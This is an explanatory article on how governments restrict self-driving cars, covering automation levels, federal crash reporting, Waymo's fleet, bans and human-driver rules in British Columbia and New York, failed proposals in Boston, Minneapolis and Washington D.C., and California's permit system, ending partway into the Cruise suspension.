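# Bans on self-driving cars: how they work and what they do to deployment and safety

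## What counts as a self-driving car, and who decides where it may drive

A self-driving car is a motor vehicle that can do all the driving, including watching the road, for at least part of a trip without a person supervising it. Passengers in the Phoenix area have been able to ride in cars with nobody at the wheel since 2020, and the service has spread to other American cities. Some governments forbid such cars, some require a person behind the wheel, and others allow them but cap the fleets or suspend them when something goes wrong. Supporters want driverless cars on the road now because they believe the cars crash less than people do. Opponents would ban them or require a human on board. Others would make companies prove that the cars are safe first.

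### The levels of automation

Most laws use terms from SAE International, an engineering standards body that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, defines these levels in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The table follows those definitions and adds an example for each level.

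| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives | A car with a blind-spot warning light |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Drives, with help | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together in some conditions | Watches the road throughout | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | Takes over when the system signals | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for slow freeway traffic |
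| 4 | Does all the driving within set limits | Rides as a passenger | A Waymo robotaxi |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Rides as a passenger | None on the market |

The legal line usually falls between Level 2 and Level 3. NHTSA reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where hardware and software together can perform the whole driving task. The Canadian province of British Columbia also bans cars at Level 3 and up, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Automated (self-driving) vehicles*. The line falls there because up to Level 2 a licensed person is watching the road, so ordinary traffic law still works. The police know whom to ticket, and a court knows whom to hold responsible. From Level 3 up, there may be nobody watching when something goes wrong, so legislators have to decide who counts as the driver.

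The line between Level 2 and Level 3 is imperfect. A Level 3 car still depends on a person who can take over, unlike a robotaxi. A good Level 2 system may handle most of a trip without help, and its user may come to feel like a passenger while legally remaining the driver. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, called the idea of evolving driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo has a commercial interest in stressing the gap between the two kinds of system, but the difference is real, since a Level 4 system cannot rely on a person to catch its mistakes as a Level 2 system can.

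A car's automation level depends on the design of its system, regardless of who is in the car. NHTSA counts a prototype as an automated driving system if its makers intend it to become one, whether or not an employee sits in the driver's seat. "Driverless" is a narrower term that means operating on public roads with no one in the car who is able or expected to take over. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers.

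Level 4 cars also have an operating domain (engineers say "operational design domain"), the set of places, roads, speeds and weather conditions the company designed the system to handle. A company may open only part of that domain to riders. In October 2026 Waymo was serving 24 square miles of Las Vegas.

### Safety operators and remote assistance

A safety operator, called a "human monitor" in some laws, sits in the driver's seat, watches the system continuously and can take control. Remote assistance staff work elsewhere and advise or direct a driverless car when it is stuck or its software can't determine how to proceed, for instance at a blocked street. The two jobs differ mainly in timing. A safety operator can, at least in principle, brake before a mistake turns into a crash, while remote staff usually step in after the software has flagged a problem, often when the car has already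 stopped.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 161,824 remote-assistance stops by Waymo cars in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or one for roughly every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the demand for remote staff appears to grow in proportion to the miles driven.

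### Permits to test and permits to carry passengers

A testing permit lets a company develop its system on public roads. It may cover only cars with a safety operator, or driverless cars as well. Running a service for the public requires separate permission, and charging for it may require further permission.

In California, two agencies make these decisions. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) authorizes testing and deployment, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry members of the public and collect fares. According to the City of Sacramento, Waymo had the DMV's authorization by November 2025 but still needed the CPUC's before it could offer rides there. The CPUC gave its approval in mid-August 2026, Hubbard notes, so for about nine months Waymo could legally operate driverless cars in Sacramento but not sell rides in them.

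### Federal, state and city powers

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle. NHTSA sets design standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls, but it does not license an automated driving system before a company puts it on the road. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the standards. Some of those standards assume a human driver, so a company that wants to build a car without a steering wheel or pedals needs an exemption. In April 2025, NHTSA announced it would expand its exemption program for autonomous vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

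States license drivers, register vehicles, set insurance requirements and write the rules of the road, so they have mainly been the ones to decide whether a car may travel with no driver. Canada divides the work similarly, with the federal government setting vehicle standards and the provinces writing traffic law.

Cities have the least power. *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), describes three situations cities face. In Florida and Texas, state law bars cities from regulating any part of robotaxi testing or operation. This is an example of preemption, in which a higher government's law overrides the rules of a lower one. In California, the state runs the permit system. As of early 2026, Washington and Illinois were still working out frameworks that would probably leave cities some authority. NACTO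 represents city transportation departments, which would like more control, and this may influence its complaint that they have "few—if any—tools". Sacramento likewise says that it issues no permits and has no regulatory authority over robotaxi companies.

Cities still control their curbs and have some influence over robotaxi companies. Tempe, Arizona, uses its curb rules to control where robotaxis may stop along more than five and a half miles of downtown curbside, according to Planning Magazine's *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge*. Austin, Texas, has no power to regulate the fleets, so its staff log incidents (296 since 2023), send the details to the company and follow up until the problem is fixed.

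Incidents on California freeways in 2026 show how federal, state and city powers differ. In May, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. The company stopped its freeway rides and filed a software recall with NHTSA, the federal regulator, covering 3,871 vehicles. It resumed the rides in late July. After more incidents in November, the state's DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway from November 11, for both rides and testing (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). A California city could not have ordered either the recall or the ban.

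### The federal crash-reporting order

Much of what the public knows about crashes involving these cars comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency first issued in June 2021. The current version took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. It applies to manufacturers and fleet operators that NHTSA lists, and covers both automated driving systems and Level 2 systems.

A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash began. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash in which the system handed over control or switched off just before impact. A crash counts even without contact with the company's car if the car allegedly contributed to it, for example by braking in a way that caused two other vehicles to collide.

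Companies have five days to report any crash that involves a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other "vulnerable road user". For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs a tow. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report, which is required only for automated driving systems. It covers property damage likely to exceed $1,000, and lesser damage if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. Fines for failing to report can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

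NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the previous, stricter version of these rules gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and covered every crash of an automated driving system, however small. NHTSA concluded that the one-day deadline was not worth the burden, since its staff often did not follow up for several days and companies tended to call about notable crashes anyway. Companies also no longer have to tell NHTSA when another driver taps a robotaxi's bumper and does $500 of damage. Counts of minor crashes from before and after June 2025 are therefore not directly comparable.

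Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written narrative. Perhaps the biggest limitation is that the order collects data on crashes but not on miles driven, so nobody can work out a crash rate from it alone. The mileage has to come from elsewhere, usually the company or a state such as California that collects its own data.

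### How much driverless driving there is

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, dominates driverless service in the United States. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in 15 metropolitan areas. City counts vary slightly between sources, partly because Waymo tends to admit riders gradually before it opens a city to everyone.

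Most of the cars are in a few places. The next table shows Bloomberg's fleet estimates from September 2026, as reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), and the mileage Waymo publishes for its five longest-running areas. The miles are "rider-only", Waymo's term for miles driven without a safety operator, with or without passengers.

| Area | Estimated cars, September 2026 | Rider-only miles through June 2026 |
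|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | more than 1,200 | 82.4 million |
| Los Angeles | more than 900 | 67.1 million |
| Phoenix | more than 500 | 92.1 million |
| Austin | more than 300 | 21.1 million |
| Atlanta | more than 200 | 8.6 million |

The five areas add up to 271.3 million miles. Miami had about 200 cars, and the other cities had around 100 or fewer each.

By June 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week (Alvarez 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*). Its California mileage rose 18 percent between the second and third quarters. If the rest of the country kept pace, the national total was around 4.7 million miles a week by September. In California, 47.9 percent of third-quarter miles had no rider aboard. In November, with its freeway service paused everywhere, Waymo said it was still providing more than half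 a million trips a week. California accounts for most of them, with about 357,000 a week in September.

Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and Volkswagen are also in the American robotaxi business, and Planning Magazine cites a Boston Consulting Group forecast of about 350,000 robotaxis nationwide by 2035. But most of the evidence so far about driverless cars in the United States is about Waymo, and it may not apply to a company with different sensors, software or safety practices.

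### The forms a restriction can take

Restrictions on these cars come in five main forms, and a government may use several at once.

- A prohibition makes it an offense to operate the car on public roads at all. British Columbia's law is of this kind, with an exception for pilot projects and for anything the province later allows by regulation.
- A human-driver rule lets the automated driving system operate only while a person sits in the driver's seat. Companies can still test, but a robotaxi business that has to pay someone to sit in every car loses much of its reason to exist. This can make the rule a de facto ban, meaning one that does not forbid driverless cars by name but makes driverless service illegal or pointless.
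- A missing legal pathway has a similar effect without anyone having voted for a ban. The traffic code may assume a human driver, or an agency may never have created the permit that a company would need.
- A cap allows driverless service but limits its size, for example by the number of cars or the area they may cover.
- A suspension takes back permission that a company already had, in whole or in part. California's freeway order is a partial one, and it stays in force until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

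## Outright bans and rules that require a human driver

British Columbia explicitly bans self-driving cars. New York has never passed such a ban, but a 1971 steering-wheel law has much the same effect on driverless service. City councilors in Boston and Minneapolis responded to Waymo's interest in their cities by proposing to require a paid person in every self-driving car.

### British Columbia

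Part 12.1 of British Columbia's *Motor Vehicle Act* (1996) forbids anyone to drive a Level 3, 4 or 5 vehicle on a highway, or to permit someone else to drive one, unless the regulations provide otherwise. "Highway" includes ordinary public roads. The legislature added Part 12.1 in 2023, and the ban took effect on April 5, 2024.

The ban applies to any vehicle whose automated system is capable of Level 3 driving or above. The Act's definition of "drive" includes causing the car to operate "with or without the automated driving system being engaged", so a person who steers a Level 3 car by hand, with the system off, commits the same offense as one who lets the car steer. The Act gives no reason for this, but a likely one is enforcement, since a police officer at the roadside usually can't tell whether the person or the system is driving.

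Under this wording, if a carmaker sent out a software update that raised its Level 2 system to Level 3, owners in British Columbia could no longer legally drive their cars until someone removed the update, even though a Level 2 system that does nearly as much of the driving is legal. A company can't avoid the ban by putting a trained employee at the wheel, as it can in New York, because the employee would be driving a prohibited vehicle. The ban therefore covers supervised tests as well as driverless service. If a company sent out an empty car, whoever dispatched it would presumably count as its driver for having caused it to operate, and the company could be charged with permitting the driving.

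*B.C. Reg. 63/2024* (The British Columbia Gazette, 2024) sets the standard ticket at 368 Canadian dollars, made up of a $320 fine and a $48 victim surcharge. The total drops to $343 if paid within 30 days. The amount is the same for all three levels, whether the vehicle is a Level 3 sedan or a robotaxi. The ticket also carries three penalty points, and the Government of British Columbia puts the maximum penalty at $2,000 and six months in prison. A company of Waymo's size could easily pay a $368 ticket, but no company can build a public service if every trip is an offense.

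The provincial cabinet can make exceptions by regulation, without going back to the legislature. It could allow Level 3 cars and keep the rest banned, allow only zero-emission vehicles, require accident reports or make manufacturers carry insurance. It could also delegate some decisions to the transport minister or to the Insurance Corporation of British Columbia, the public auto insurer.

British Columbia has no pilot program so far, and *Autonomous vehicles*, a 2026 survey of Canadian rules by the law firm Osler, found that the province had announced no plans for one. The government says it banned these vehicles because they need more testing and policy work before they can be considered safe for public use. But the ban also stops companies from doing that testing on the province's roads, so British Columbia is in practice waiting for evidence from elsewhere.

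Waymo's lobbyists have tried to change this in numerous meetings with officials at the Insurance Corporation, the transport ministry and the finance minister's office, according to iPhone in Canada's *Waymo Lobbies B.C. Government to Lift Ban on Self-Driving Taxis*, which drew on the provincial lobbying registry and a report by the newspaper group Postmedia. In March 2026 the ministry said that it knew of Waymo's interest but was not pursuing any trials, and that Waymo had not yet met the federal requirements for an exemption from current rules. The ban was still in force on April 14, 2026, and there is no sign that the province has approved a pilot since. iPhone in Canada, a technology site, predicts that Waymo will never beat the province's taxi lobby, which it credits with keeping Uber out for eight years, but the ministry gave other reasons for its position.

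Comparing British Columbia with Ontario suggests what effect the ban has had. Ontario has had a pilot program for testing Level 3 to 5 vehicles since 2016, and in October 2026 Waymo announced that the province had admitted it. Reynolds (2026) reported in *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto under pilot program for self-driving vehicles* that the company would start that fall by mapping streets and making test runs with a driver behind the wheel, and that it hopes to carry its first passengers in 2028. Those test runs would be illegal in Vancouver. But Toronto has no driverless Waymo rides yet either, so British Columbia has probably missed some supervised testing but not yet a working robotaxi service. The difference will grow if Waymo keeps to its Toronto schedule.

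Provincial rules for private owners already differ. Osler notes that members of the public in Québec may use a Level 3 car if it is authorized for sale in Canada. The same car would be illegal to drive in British Columbia.

### New York

New York's restriction comes from section 1226 of the state's traffic law, which requires anyone operating a motor vehicle to keep at least one hand on the steering mechanism while the vehicle is moving (New York State Senate, *Control of steering mechanism*). The only exception is for disabled drivers, who may use a prosthetic device or aid instead. The section sets no penalty of its own.

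New York's rule against hands-free driving dates from 1971, according to testimony to state legislators by the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group that wanted it repealed. The group argued that nobody in 1971 could have foreseen automated driving, and that New York was the only state that still forbade hands-free systems. The governor at the time of the testimony agreed and proposed repealing the section, but it is still in force. As worded, it also applies to some cars that British Columbia's ban doesn't cover, since a driver who takes both hands off the wheel while a Level 2 system steers is breaking the rule.

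In 2017 the legislature created a one-year testing program. FleetOwner reported that it relaxed the hand rule for tests and demonstrations approved by the state's commissioner of motor vehicles. The state police had to supervise, and companies needed at least $5 million in insurance. According to Mass Transit's *Governor Cuomo Announces Autonomous Vehicle Testing to Begin in New York State*, a person with a valid license also had to be in the driver's seat at all times on public highways. Legislators have kept extending the program, which is still running nine years later, but they have never added an exception for a car with nobody at the wheel.

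New York City requires its own permit on top of the state's, which gives it more say over self-driving cars than most American cities have. The New York City Mayor's Office (2024) opened applications in March 2024, on condition that a trained driver sit behind the wheel at all times. According to *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*, from the city's transportation department (NYC DOT), a company needs the state's testing permit before it can get the city's, which costs $5,000 a year. To carry paying passengers, it would also need a license from the Taxi and Limousine Commission. Waymo's permit allowed eight cars to operate in Manhattan south of 112th Street and around downtown Brooklyn.

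In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul tried to use her budget bill to allow driverless service in New York State outside New York City. The state's memorandum supporting the bill described a pilot program for the "limited deployment" of for-hire autonomous cars, in which the motor vehicles commissioner would approve or deny each application. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) reported that municipalities such as Buffalo and Albany could have opted in and that each company would have paid a $1 million fee to take part.

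The plan was cautious. Its driverless part would have taken effect a year after enactment and expired on April 1, 2028. Even if the legislature had passed it on April 1, 2026, the first day of the fiscal year, companies could have operated legally for only one year before they needed a new law, and only in cities much smaller than the one Waymo most wanted to enter.

Hochul dropped the plan on February 19 in her 30-day amendments, which Streetsblog Empire State's *Friday Headlines* describes as a governor's last chance to change a budget proposal before the legislature responds. Her office confirmed the decision that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). A spokesman told reporters that after talks with legislators and others, "it was clear that the support was not there". Newsday listed taxi drivers, labor groups and some legislators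 among the opponents. Jefferson adds safety advocates and the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' group that Uber backs.

The legislature never voted on the driverless pilot, so its level of support there is unknown. Jeremy Cooney, who chairs the state senate's transportation committee, objected when Hochul withdrew it, according to WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026). Her January bill had combined permission for driverless for-hire cars with an extension of the testing program. The final version, the New York State Legislature's *S. 9008--C* (2026), keeps the extension but drops the permission.

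Lobbying money may explain part of the outcome, but organized opposition from drivers and unions explains it at least as well. Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying*, found that Waymo spent about $1.1 million on lobbying the state in the first half of 2026. Uber and a group it backs reported $13.8 million, and the change to car-insurance law that they wanted mostly went through. Jefferson links each company's result to its spending, but two proposals are a small sample, and Hochul withdrew the robotaxi plan only seven weeks into those six months.

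Waymo's permit to test cars in New York City expired on March 31, 2026. Waymo's eight test cars had always had a person at the wheel, so the end of the test took no driverless cars off the city's streets. As of September 21, no company had approval to run driverless service anywhere in the state.

Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the company's failure there to Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the taxi lobby and labor unions, and argues that the reason is political, not technical. Politics may well be why the law hasn't changed. But state law requires a driver, so even a friendlier mayor could not have let Waymo operate without one, and Hochul's plan would have excluded the city anyway.

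Both sides have since prepared for another attempt. Two Bronx legislators, Karines Reyes and Luis Sepulveda, introduced a bill to ban robotaxis outright, which would add to the existing, unintentional ban. In September a new group, A Better Road Forward, began campaigning for self-driving cars in the state. Waymo confirmed to Jefferson that it funds and advises the group. The group's advisory board includes a former state motor vehicles commissioner and a former speaker of the New York City Council.

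### Boston

Boston's measure is still a proposal. Councilors Henry Santana and Erin Murphy sponsored it, and it went to the council's government operations committee on August 6, 2025, according to the City of Boston's notice for the *City Council Committee On Government Operations Hearing On Docket #1432*. Its title refers to the safety and efficacy of commercial autonomous vehicles for workers, emergency first responders and residents.

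A proposed Boston ordinance would ban self-driving cars until the city has studied how the technology affects the employment of ride-share drivers and other permit requirements are in place (Bloomberg Law, *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo*, 2025). After that, the cars could operate only with a human safety operator on board who can intervene.

During the pause, Boston would resemble British Columbia, where even a self-driving car with a safety operator is illegal. Afterwards, it would resemble New York, but Boston would let companies operate commercially with someone in each car, while New York's exception covers only testing.

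The study could not change the final rule. If it found that robotaxis put few drivers out of work, the pause could end, but the city would still require a safety operator. That is hard to reconcile with waiting for evidence, at least about jobs, although the sponsors could still argue that the operator is there for safety. The city would also have considerable control over how long the pause lasted, because it would be responsible for the study.

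The proposal still needed work at the end of October 2025. The council does not appear to have voted on it since, and its exact status in late 2026 is unclear. It isn't law, so it has not kept any self-driving cars off Boston's streets.

The dispute has also reached Cambridge, across the river. *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reported in October that several groups had testified before the Transportation Committee there about the economic and safety risks of autonomous vehicles.

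### Minneapolis

Minneapolis got further than Boston, partly because the state had failed to act. In spring 2026, Minnesota legislators from both parties agreed that self-driving cars needed statewide rules, but they disagreed about how safe the cars are and how they would affect the local economy, and no bill passed. According to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026), this left cities to deal with the cars on their own, although it was unclear whether they had the legal authority.

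Progressive members of the Minneapolis City Council went ahead with an ordinance that would require a human monitor in every driverless rideshare vehicle. They wanted the monitor in the driver's seat, citing safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). The monitor would need a driver's license. Companies would also have to pay monitors at least a minimum wage, Rogelberg reported in September in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (2026).

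The Minneapolis ordinance would have been a de facto ban, since a company would have had to pay a wage for every hour a car was on the road, even when empty. Mayor Jacob Frey's office called it "a back door ban". Frey wanted the state to write the rules, and his spokesperson warned that the ordinance would encourage the legislature to preempt the city. Waymo objected that the ordinance went too far and would limit its ability to operate in the city. The sponsors openly said that protecting drivers' jobs was one of their aims.

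A committee of the whole council approved the ordinance on September 29, 2026, by 7 votes to 4, with two members absent, and the council passed it on October 1. Frey then vetoed it (CBS News, *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*). An attempt to override him on October 15 failed because only 7 members voted for it, with 5 against, and it needed 9 of the council's 13 votes (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*).

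A successful override would not have changed anything on the road at first, because the ordinance was not due to take effect until October 2027. Supporters saw the delay as an advantage because it would give the city time to study the issue, but the ordinance would not have stopped a company from starting driverless service during that year. Waymo has been test-driving in Minneapolis since last winter with people behind the wheel and has not yet carried customers. The monitor rule would have affected Waymo only once it wanted to remove those people. By then the state might have overruled the city, or a court might have found that Minneapolis lacked the authority to impose the rule.

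The ordinance's backers have promised to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). "We're not done," council member Robin Wonsley said after the vote. The same week, the city council in neighboring St. Paul told its planning commission to study autonomous vehicles and suggest possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protections.

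### Which measures have kept driverless cars off the road

| Place | What the measure forbids | Exceptions | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Driving a Level 3, 4 or 5 vehicle on a public road, even with the system off | Whatever the cabinet allows by regulation; no pilot so far | In force since April 5, 2024 | No legal driverless service, and no legal testing even with a safety operator |
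| New York State | Operating a moving car without a hand on the wheel | Approved tests with a licensed person in the driver's seat | In force; the governor withdrew her driverless pilot on February 19, 2026 | No driverless service; Waymo's eight-car supervised test in New York City ended on March 31, 2026 |
| Boston | All self-driving operation during a study and pause, then operation without a safety operator | Cars with a safety operator, once the pause ends | Proposed in 2025; apparently no vote | None |
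| Minneapolis | Driverless rideshare vehicles without a licensed, paid human monitor | None for rideshare vehicles without a monitor | Passed October 1, 2026, then vetoed; override failed 7–5 on October 15 | None; Waymo still tests with people at the wheel |

Only the British Columbia and New York laws have kept driverless cars off a road. The effect is clearer in New York, where Waymo had cars in Manhattan and wanted to run a driverless service in the state but could not legally do so. British Columbia's ban makes such a service illegal, but it is less clear whether Waymo would have started one by now without the ban. The company has not yet carried passengers in Toronto, where the province is willing to allow it, and the British Columbia ministry also pointed to an unmet federal requirement. The Boston and Minneapolis measures never took effect, and neither did Hochul's pilot, which would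 have loosened New York's rules.

The two laws that work were in place before Waymo began pressing to enter. In those places, the company has to persuade a government to change the law, and so far it has failed. In Boston and Minneapolis, opponents need a new rule and have not got one into force. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the law already in place when the first robotaxi company arrived.

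## Permits, fleet caps, suspensions and laws that override cities

Washington, D.C., tried in 2026 to replace its rule requiring a human driver with a permit system and a cap on fleets, but the attempt failed in November and the stricter rule remains. California has issued permits for driverless cars for years and has also taken them away, once from a company that never got its driverless permits back. Cities in Texas and Arizona have no say over self-driving cars, and bills in Congress could reduce the states' say too.

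### Washington, D.C.

Companies may test self-driving cars in the District of Columbia only with an operator on board, according to Fischer and Reinstein (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight in *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*. This is partly because the D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Requirement Congressional Review Emergency Amendment Act of 2025* (2025) prohibited driverless testing without a permit when there was no such permit to apply for. Companies testing with an operator needed only to notify the District Department of Transportation.

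The District had told DDOT to recommend how to deploy driverless cars safely, but the report, promised for the fall of 2025, was late. According to Axios' *Why D.C. hasn't greenlit Waymo and other robotaxis* (2025), a bill to legalize the cars was still in committee that December because the committee's chairman, Charles Allen, would not move it until the report came out. By then Waymo had been testing in the city for more than a year.

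Allen introduced his own bill in May 2026. In a letter accompanying the D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), he called the technology "exciting, but nascent". More than 80 people and organizations testified at the committee's 10-hour hearing in July. Allen then published a much-changed version dated November 9. The table draws on Rogers (2026), *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, an analysis for the Innovation Majority Institute.

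| Provision | Bill as introduced in May | Bill as revised on November 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the fleet cap | DDOT could do it by regulation, after approving a company's expansion plan | Only a new law could do it |
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Permit fee | $5 million | $750 per vehicle |
| Fee per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Deadline for reporting crashes | 8 hours | 12 hours |
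| Right to organize for rideshare drivers | Not included | Included |

The revised cap was 200 vehicles per operator and 800 citywide. Rogers estimates that charging, cleaning and maintenance keep perhaps a third or more of a fleet off the road at any time, so an operator might have had around 130 cars in service. Waymo's entire Miami fleet was about 200 cars in September, so the cap would have allowed a service of about that size. But a company that reached the cap would have needed the council's permission to grow, and the council could have refused even if the cars had an excellent record.

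Under the new fees, a company with 200 cars would have paid $165,000 to apply and get its permit, compared with $6 million under the May version. A small competitor might have been able to afford that, although it would still have owed 7.5 cents per mile.

Another change set deadlines for DDOT to decide on driverless testing permits and commercial applications. If DDOT missed a deadline, the application would count as approved. DDOT had already been late with its report, and under the old arrangement that delay had acted as a restriction. Automatic approval would have stopped delays from having that effect, but at the risk of approving a weak application that staff were too busy to read.

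The labor provisions were new for an American city, according to Rogers. Rideshare drivers, and independent contractors who repair robotaxis or their chargers, would have gained the right to organize and bargain collectively. Federal labor law generally doesn't give independent contractors that right. The District's taxi regulator could also have limited remote operators' hours, required them to hold driver's licenses and set how many cars each could oversee. For the first three years, a quarter of the fee revenue left after administrative costs would have gone to retraining rideshare drivers for jobs in the robotaxi industry.

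Even if the council had passed the bill this year, paid rides would have been unlikely before 2028. The bill needed the mayor's signature, a 30-day review by Congress and money in an approved city budget before it could take effect. DDOT would then have had 60 days to open applications for driverless testing and 225 days to open them for commercial service. A company would have needed at least 90 days and 75,000 miles of driverless testing in the District before applying for commercial service.

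The test would not have caused most of the delay. Commercial applications could have opened as late as 165 days after testing applications, which left time for 90 days of driving if DDOT issued testing permits quickly. To cover 75,000 miles in 90 days, a company with 10 cars would have had to drive each one about 83 miles a day. That mileage would have been enough to reveal whether the cars had trouble with the city's traffic circles and motorcades, but far too little to measure how often they cause serious injuries.

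The committee voted the bill down on November 12, two days after Allen presented the new version (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Because the council's two-year term ends at the end of the year, supporters will need a new bill in 2027. The District still has no route to driverless service, so council members who thought the revised bill too permissive got a stricter result by defeating it, as did any who thought its cap too tight.

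### How California issues permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, and a company must get them in that order. New rules that took effect in stages from April 28, 2026, require 50,000 miles of testing in each of the two test phases for light vehicles, or 100,000 miles in total before commercial use, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

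The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for its stated use. According to the law firm Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), the DMV must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" before it grants a deployment permit, but the rules never define the phrase. This gives the DMV considerable freedom to decide, so a company can complete all the required miles and still not know whether it will get a permit.

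A permit also covers a particular way of operating. The rules list seven kinds of change that require the DMV's approval, from the level of automation to the days the cars run, and each change can bring new mileage and paperwork requirements. A company with a weekday service, for example, needs approval to add Sundays. This gives the DMV repeated chances to review the company, but it slows harmless changes as well as risky ones.

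The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides who may carry passengers. It runs the following four programs (CPUC, 2022; Inside Global Tech, *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits*, 2022).

| CPUC program | Safety operator on board | Fares | Sharing a car with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Required | No | No |
| Driverless pilot | Not required | No | No |
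| Drivered deployment | Required | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless deployment | Not required | Yes | Yes |

A company can therefore carry passengers for free before it may charge them, and it can charge them while someone is still at the wheel. The pilot programs require the matching DMV testing permit, so the CPUC's decision always depends on an earlier one by the DMV.

Expanding a service also requires approval from both agencies. When Waymo wanted to serve a larger area and use a new vehicle model called the Ojai, the DMV approved the change, and Waymo then sent the CPUC an updated passenger safety plan. The CPUC's consumer protection staff approved the plan on August 14, 2026, in a letter titled *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026). Waymo had needed this approval to serve Sacramento. The commissioners did not have to vote on it,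 and the city had no vote.

### Why California cities cannot refuse

California's vehicle code applies uniformly across the state, and cities can regulate matters it covers only with the legislature's express permission. The legislature gave the DMV authority over self-driving cars in 2012 but never gave cities any. A committee of the Los Angeles City Council (2025) heard from the city's transportation department in December 2025 that California cities could not require permits for self-driving cars or set operating rules for them unless state law changed. In 2024, State Senator Dave Cortese tried to give cities some control over robotaxi services through a bill, SB 915, but withdrew it after an Assembly committee weakened it.

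San Diego's institutions have opposed or questioned robotaxis but have not been able to stop them. The Metropolitan Transit System, which runs public transit there and regulates taxis and other for-hire vehicles for 10 cities in the county, opposed Waymo's expansion in January 2026, according to the local public broadcaster KPBS (2026). Mikhail Hussein, who leads the United Taxi Workers of San Diego, told KPBS that driverless cars were "not fair competition". The transit agency can set conditions for taxis with drivers but not for Waymo's driverless cars.

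In September the city council followed with a resolution calling for more safeguards. *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) reports the resolution alongside recent cases of driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency crews. The resolution can put pressure on state officials, who have the power to act, but it doesn't require Waymo to change anything. A ban by the council would have had no legal force, whereas Minneapolis can at least argue that it has the authority to impose one.

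California's 2026 rules let local officials, such as a fire chief, close an area to driverless cars during an emergency, but a city council still can't ban the cars from an area permanently. Officials send companies an electronic message marking the closed area, and each company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes and keep others out until the emergency ends. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company then has 72 hours to respond.

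### How the state suspended Cruise

In 2023 Waymo's main rival in San Francisco was Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM). On August 10 the CPUC allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck on an emergency call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and the company agreed. This temporary cap was still in place when a much worse crash happened.

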